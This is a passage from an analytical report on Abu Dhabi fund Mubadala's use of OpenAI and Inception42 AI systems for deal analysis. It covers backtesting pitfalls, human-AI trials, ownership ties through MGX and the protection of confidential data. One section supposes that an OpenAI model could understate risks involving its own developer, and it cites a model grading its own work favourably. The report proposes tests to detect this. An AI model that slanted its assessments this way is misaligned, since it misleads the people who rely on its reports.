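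Removing names and dates is the usual way to keep a model from relying on what it remembers about a company. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev found that their model could rarely identify the company after this was done, and they got a similar result for a year after the model's training data ended. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), however, shows that a language model could reproduce exact past values of economic and market data, and that it still used what it remembered when told to ignore anything after a certain date. The model was also good at identifying the companies described in disguised text. Bare tables of accounts probably give fewer clues than text, so this finding doesn't invalidate the earlier study, but it weakens any historical test that uses news or transcripts of management calls.

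The cleanest way to avoid look-ahead bias is to test models on events that haven't happened yet. In late 2025 the research company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%. The contest ruled out look-ahead bias, but two weeks of leveraged trading in volatile assets mostly measures luck and appetite for risk. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on live prices of American shares and prediction-market contracts. Models that ranked high for general ability did not reliably trade better. All of these models are now well out of date, and their successors may do better. Still, a fund shouldn't assume that a model that is better at reading accounts is also better at picking shares.

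### Analysts working with AI

People at Mubadala will presumably use the system rather than hand decisions to it, so the relevant measure is how well people and AI perform together. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4, in an experiment that included a task very close to an investment analyst's. On a set of product-development tasks, those with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated clearly higher.

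The researchers chose a second task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants received a company's sales figures and notes from interviews with its staff, and had to recommend which of its brands to invest in. The sales figures alone pointed to a wrong answer, and the interviews contained the details needed to correct it. Consultants without AI answered correctly about 84% of the time, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

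Current models would very likely solve that particular case. But the harm came from people accepting a fluent answer where the model was weak, and that can still happen with better models. Their weaknesses are less obvious, and people may check their work less because it is usually right. In Tang and Carson's small trial, analysts spent half of their review time checking the AI's report, which seems a healthy proportion. It would be more informative to see whether they still did so after a year of mostly good reports.

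### Investors using the same models

If many funds consult the same few models, they may start to favor the same companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

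The evidence from trading partly contradicts this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) replaced the people in a classic herding experiment with language models. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people do, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd.

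The two results are compatible because a model may ignore what other investors do and still reach the same conclusion if those investors have asked a similar model about the same public documents. The hints differed in the herding experiment, but two funds that screen the same commercial database with the same model have nearly identical hints, so they may bid up the same companies.

Mubadala's contrarian agent will be less useful if it runs on the model that helped write the proposals, because it may make the same errors. A model from another developer would be a somewhat better critic, but less independent than it looks if the strongest models tend to make the same mistakes. A person who has read the contracts is probably still the best protection against these errors.

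### What carries over to Mubadala's portfolio

The tests with the highest scores use public filings, but listed shares and bonds are only about a fifth of what Mubadala owns. Vals AI writes its questions so that each has a single correct answer in the sources. Questions about a private deal may not have one, because the accounts may cover three years instead of ten, the seller has chosen which files to include, and there may be no similar company with a public price. Scores on filings are therefore best read as an upper limit for the same model in a data room, and the guessing rate deserves more weight than it would at a fund that buys listed shares.

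Mubadala could test a system on its own deals, but it has few outcomes to learn from. Suppose it wanted to confirm an advantage as large as the one Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported, with the AI right 60% of the time and people 53%. For a standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of predictions needed from each side is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.53 \times 0.47\,]}{(0.60-0.53)^2} \approx 780$$

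At an illustrative 30 large private deals a year, that would take 26 years, plus the wait for the last results. Having the AI and the committee judge the same deals would reduce the number of deals needed, but the test would probably still take longer than a chief executive would wait.

Mubadala could test the system sooner by using companies' yearly results. It already collects monthly figures from the companies it owns, so it could have the system predict whether each one's cash flow will beat its plan, record the predictions, and check them 12 months later. With 150 companies, it would have 780 predictions in a little over five years. It might need more, because a recession or a jump in interest rates affects many companies at once, so their results aren't independent. This would test forecasting rather than the choice of deals, but a system that can't forecast the companies Mubadala knows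 best is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones.

Mubadala's old deal files are less exposed to look-ahead bias than the history of listed shares, because a model's training data probably doesn't include the confidential accounts of a company that Mubadala considered in 2018. But newspapers covered the larger sales, and the training data may show which companies later collapsed. Mubadala could start with the small, obscure deals in its archive and, before each test, question the model about the company to check whether its training data covered it.

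## Ownership ties and OpenAI's search for funding

Mubadala has a financial interest in both companies that will supply its AI system. It is an investor in G42, the parent of Inception42, and a shareholder in MGX, which has invested in OpenAI. The Circuit reported both stakes in July 2025.

### Who owns what

Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that Abu Dhabi launched MGX with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, completed in March 2026, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. MGX also backs two of OpenAI's rivals, xAI and Anthropic. It joined a $20 billion round at xAI and invested in Anthropic repeatedly, at valuations that rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, then bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's Anthropic stake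 showed a paper gain of about $20 billion on 19 November.

*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX raised close to $50 billion from outside investors and is putting it into OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres. Those investors will take part of any profit, so Mubadala's share of a gain on OpenAI is probably smaller than its share of MGX. According to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026), Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX. He also chairs ADIA.

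| Owner | What it owns | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | All of Mubadala | Mubadala, 2022 |
| Mubadala | A stake in G42 | The Circuit, July 2025 |
| Mubadala | A stake in MGX | The Circuit, July 2025 |
| G42 | Inception42, a subsidiary | Gulf News, November 2026 |
| MGX | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Stanciuc, October 2026 |

None of these sources gives a percentage for Mubadala's stakes or MGX's. As a founding partner, G42 may also own part of MGX, which would give Mubadala a second, smaller interest in OpenAI through G42.

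It is unclear whether Mubadala also holds OpenAI shares directly. Neither The Circuit nor Varghese mentions such a holding, but neither article is meant to list everything Mubadala owns.

MGX also holds stakes in OpenAI's competitors, so Abu Dhabi's investors are less likely to need OpenAI in particular to win. If Mubadala had chosen Anthropic's models, MGX would have had an interest in that supplier too. The ownership ties give Mubadala more reason to prefer OpenAI or Anthropic to Google, which is not among MGX's reported holdings.

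### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI was struggling to raise money when it signed the four agreements. The table tracks the funding round through 2026. Almost all of its information comes from unnamed sources, and the outlets in the last column often repeat another outlet's reporting.

| Date | Report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion | Six unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
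| 5 October | MGX discusses a group of UAE funds that could invest up to $10 billion; BlackRock is also in talks | Bloomberg; none of the three companies confirmed it |
| 30 October | OpenAI cuts its target to about $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| 2 November | Abu Dhabi announces the four agreements | Official announcement |
| 6 November | Investors pay in $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more to come | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg |
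| 12 November | OpenAI has raised $15 billion | A social media post citing CNBC |
| 1 December | OpenAI has secured about $11 billion and gives investors more time | Six unnamed people, in the Financial Times |

A lead investor normally negotiates the valuation, but Stanciuc reports that in October OpenAI had no lead investor and presented its own figure as fixed. By the end of the month it had accepted a valuation about 11% lower, which was still 47% above the $852 billion at which it had raised money in March.

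Investors had several reasons to hesitate. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that they were frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances. In September, OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. AI shares were falling, and OpenAI had to compete with Anthropic's share sale for many of the same investors.

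UAE investors, including MGX, would probably be the largest backers of the reduced round, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). If they put in the full $10 billion discussed earlier, they would supply half of the round. Bloomberg's sources did not say who had paid the first $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), so it is unclear how much of the UAE money, if any, has arrived. The reports name MGX and refer to other UAE funds, but do not name Mubadala as a participant in its own right.

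The amount OpenAI raised is also uncertain. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relays the $15 billion figure from a post on X. Three weeks later, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports $11 billion from a first close, the date when the first group of investors completes its purchase. The higher figure might include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The $11 billion figure is safer because two separate reports support it.

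### No reported link to an investment

No published source says that the Mubadala agreement was a condition of an investment in OpenAI, or that any investor received something in return for it. The official announcement does not mention the funding round. Lee reports the agreements and the funding talks together but does not say that one depended on the other.

OpenAI's deadline for investors to commit was Friday 30 October, the signing was on Monday, and the $11 billion arrived that Friday. This timing invites suspicion, but it is better evidence that both sides wanted good news that week than that they traded a contract for shares. Organisers fix the date of an annual energy conference long in advance, and Abu Dhabi's government began its project with OpenAI early in 2026, before OpenAI had set out to raise this money. OpenAI also counted Mubadala among its users a year before the signing.

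One reported term of the funding round makes a connection more plausible. Dina writes that OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region "as part of the deal". If the unnamed sources are right, the negotiators were willing to combine an investment with a commercial arrangement. But OpenAI would be the customer in that arrangement, whereas it is the supplier under the Mubadala agreement.

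OpenAI's planned stock market listing in 2027 might produce better evidence. American rules require a company going public to disclose significant dealings with its directors, executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. MGX may well own less than that, since a $10 billion stake would be only 0.8% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. Even if MGX owned more than 5%, OpenAI could leave out a customer contract with Mubadala, because the contract would be with MGX's shareholder rather than MGX itself.

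### Favouring a supplier that an affiliate part-owns

An investor that part-owns a supplier earns something back from every contract it gives that supplier. Mubadala's gain from a contract with OpenAI is probably tiny. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Suppose Mubadala pays OpenAI $20 million a year, MGX owns 1% of OpenAI, and Mubadala is entitled to half of MGX's gains. These three figures are hypothetical because the real ones are not public. At the same ratio of value to revenue, the contract would add $500 million to OpenAI's value, and Mubadala's share would be $2.5 million. That one-off gain would not justify spending $20 million every year.

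The publicity could be worth more than the contract. If news that a large sovereign investor relies on OpenAI's models raised OpenAI's valuation by 1%, Mubadala's share of the gain would be $62.5 million on the same assumptions. Publicity also seems a weak motive, because a company with $50 billion of revenue already has many well-known customers. The round was still short of its target a month after the announcement, so any reassurance the announcement gave investors was modest.

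A more realistic danger is that nobody at Mubadala feels free to object. The government that owns Mubadala signed its own agreement with OpenAI on the same day, with the crown prince present. In 2022, Mubadala's chief executive sat on the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, and on the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees the fund's strategy. An analyst who found that another company's model read contracts better might hesitate to say so, and that hesitation would not show up in any financial calculation.

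Under Principle 14 of the Santiago Principles, the voluntary code for sovereign funds, a fund's dealings with third parties, including suppliers, should rest on "economic and financial grounds" and follow clear rules. In its response to the principle, Mubadala describes a code of conduct for business partners, a "rigorous screening procedure" and purchasing rules, but does not explain what happens when a bidder belongs to a group in which Mubadala invests. Mubadala also has an international certificate for its anti-bribery controls, but those mainly guard against improper payments, and a contract can benefit another of the government's companies without such a payment.

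Competitive testing is the best way to address this concern. Mubadala could give several models the files from 20 old deals and have its analysts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. OpenAI might not win, since its strongest model trailed several rivals on Vals AI's questions about company filings. The leading model changes often, so the contract would also have to let Mubadala repeat the test and switch. The parties have not said whether Mubadala compared OpenAI with its rivals before it signed.

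Mubadala's tie to Inception42 may be closer, but Inception42's work is harder to test because mediocre engineering can go unnoticed for some time when the model is good. A fairer comparison would have a second firm connect the same model to the same sample of documents, then compare how many clauses each system missed.

Rules on dealings with related companies exist largely to protect minority shareholders, who lose when the controlling owner steers business to itself. Mubadala has no minority shareholders, so if it overpays G42, the loss falls mainly on the government of Abu Dhabi, which could stop the practice. The government's audit authority reviews Mubadala's accounts and may examine them further, as Mubadala notes in its self-assessment. Dealings with G42 are therefore a less serious concern than they would be at a listed company, but government ownership and auditing do little to protect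 the sellers and co-investors whose documents pass through the system.

### Assessing OpenAI, its rivals and its customers

Mubadala's staff will eventually want to use the system to analyse an investment that affects OpenAI. It could be a proposal to buy OpenAI's shares, but investments in companies that depend on OpenAI may be more common. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI has more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres. Many of the companies that build, power or lend to those data centres therefore rely on OpenAI to pay its bills, and Mubadala buys infrastructure.

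Suppose a data-centre company expects $100 million in cash next year, growing by 3% a year, and OpenAI is its main tenant. If an analyst thinks OpenAI is a safe tenant, a required return of 8% might be reasonable, which values the company at $100 million / (0.08 − 0.03), or $2,000 million. If OpenAI seems risky, the analyst might require 10%, and the value falls to $1,429 million. An OpenAI model that slightly understates the risk of having OpenAI as a tenant could therefore add $571 million to the estimate without making a factual error.

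This could happen without anyone at OpenAI planning it. A model learns from text that includes its developer's publicity, and further training may make it cautious about criticising the developer. Training it to be careful about OpenAI's finances could equally make it too harsh. Krumdick and colleagues found that a language model seemed to grade its own spreadsheets more favourably. That is different from favouring its developer, but it is a reason to check for that bias too.

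An analyst can easily check the model for bias about OpenAI by giving it the data-centre file twice, once with OpenAI as the tenant and once with an invented company that has identical finances, and comparing the recommended returns. Over 50 files, a consistent gap would show a bias and roughly how large it is. The model might recognise OpenAI from its revenue even under the invented name, so the test works best on files where the tenant's accounts play a small part. A real difference in prospects could also explain part of the gap, because the model has information about OpenAI that it lacks about an invented company. The analyst would therefore have to read the model's reasons as well.

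The committee could get a second opinion from another developer's model, but that developer would have its own interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and MGX owns shares in both companies. Google competes with both. No leading developer is neutral about OpenAI, so if two models disagree, the committee may learn only that it needs to look more closely.

Recusal is a stronger protection. Mubadala could bar the system from recommending anything on OpenAI, its direct rivals and companies that depend heavily on them. The rule needs a threshold, perhaps 10% of a company's revenue or costs, because a large share of companies now buy something from OpenAI. Below that level, the model could assess the deal and a person would check its conclusions about OpenAI. Above it, the model could still extract dates and figures with links to the source pages, but people would choose the required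 return and write the recommendation.

People already make the final decision at Mubadala, but this addresses the concern less well than it might seem. If a paper gave a required return of 8%, which is an ordinary figure, the committee would have no reason to question it unless the paper disclosed that a model from the main tenant had suggested it. It would also be sensible for any committee member who holds a post at MGX or G42 to disclose that.

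### Confidential deal data

Sellers give Mubadala documents that their competitors would like to have. If Mubadala considered buying 10% of a start-up that sells AI agents to accountants, for example, the data room would contain the start-up's customer list, prices and plans for next year. OpenAI sells AI products for financial work, so if Mubadala's analysts put those files into a system that OpenAI runs, they would be putting them on a competitor's computers.

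OpenAI could in principle train future models on the files, and its staff could see them while fixing a fault or investigating misuse. OpenAI's standard terms for business customers in 2025 ruled out training on their data by default. That promise does not limit how long OpenAI keeps the files or which employees may open them. Mubadala may also have negotiated its own terms, which are not public.

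OpenAI is less likely to pass the files on to MGX. An investor with a small stake usually receives a company's financial reports but has no right to its customers' documents. OpenAI would also risk most of its revenue, which now comes from selling to organisations, as Landymore notes. Few of them would stay if it passed their files to shareholders. Mubadala and MGX don't need OpenAI to share information anyway, because they are affiliates and their staff can talk to each other.

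Inception42 is probably the more practical problem. Its engineers would learn how Mubadala screens companies and what worries its committee, even if they never copied a file. Inception, which is Inception42's sister business or predecessor, sells other investors a product for the same work. An engineer who spent a year at Mubadala and the next at a rival fund would find it hard not to use what they had learned. The contract could bar engineers assigned to Mubadala from working with competing funds for a fixed period and give Mubadala ownership of the checklists they write there.

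For the documents themselves, Mubadala could insist on several limits:

- no training on its files, including by subcontractors
- deletion within a set number of days
- a log of every OpenAI or Inception42 employee who opens a file, which Mubadala can inspect
- separate storage for each deal

A contract between Mubadala and OpenAI cannot override what Mubadala has promised the seller. If the start-up's confidentiality agreement allows only Mubadala's staff and professional advisers to see the data room, a lawyer would have to decide whether an AI supplier counts as an adviser. Mubadala could ask the seller for consent, but the seller might refuse. For such files, Mubadala could use its own computers to run an open-weight model, which is one that its developer publishes for others to run, so that the documents never reach OpenAI. That model may be somewhat weaker, which is acceptable for a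 handful of sensitive deals.

Under Principle 20 of the Santiago code, a fund should not use privileged information from its government to compete with private companies. Mubadala states that it neither has nor seeks such access. The four agreements make this principle easier to break. OpenAI's models will check permit applications for the Abu Dhabi government, and an application can reveal a company's plan to open a factory months before the company announces it. If Mubadala's system could search those applications, the fund would have an advantage over private investors. No source suggests that the government and Mubadala will connect their systems, and separate accounts with separate permissions would prevent such searches.

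### The case for the agreement, and reactions to it

An owner has good reason to learn how a company's product works. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from organisations, so its value depends heavily on whether large customers find its models useful enough to keep paying for them. Mubadala could learn more about that from a year of using GPT models to read data rooms than from OpenAI's presentations to investors, and MGX could use that knowledge when OpenAI next asks for money. Mubadala would be only one customer, and an unusual one, but investors who complain about OpenAI's opaque finances have little other evidence of this kind.

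The benefit depends on Mubadala being willing to report bad results. If analysts found that the system missed one clause in ten, MGX would find that useful, but almost everyone else involved in the agreement would not welcome it. Once OpenAI's shares trade publicly, a customer that learned of unreleased products or serious faults might also have to keep that information from anyone who trades the shares.

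Mubadala may get better service because its affiliate owns shares in OpenAI. OpenAI has reason to send good engineers and fix faults quickly for a customer whose affiliate could invest again. Smaller funds that buy the standard product would have to wait for the same improvements.

Abu Dhabi presents the agreements as part of a wider policy of using AI across government and industry. Seen this way, using the same suppliers for oil, permits and investment is deliberate. Engineers can reuse what they learn, the emirate trains local staff on one set of tools, and G42 gains experience that it can sell abroad. These are legitimate aims for a government, but they differ from picking the best tool for reading contracts. Principle 14 calls for economic and financial grounds, and under Principle 19 a fund should disclose any other considerations that affect its investment decisions. The code has no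 equivalent disclosure rule for a fund's choice of software, so Mubadala could comply fully without explaining how far policy influenced its choice of OpenAI.

Public reaction has focused on the government project. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National argued in an editorial the day after the signings that technology and reliable government "can reinforce one another" and that the agreements mattered well beyond the emirate. A favourable editorial in a local paper is weak evidence of wider opinion. Outside the UAE, most attention went to OpenAI's finances, and reports on its funding describe Abu Dhabi as a source of money. The use of OpenAI's models to choose investments has attracted little public praise or criticism, perhaps because a single sentence about it gives commentators little to discuss.
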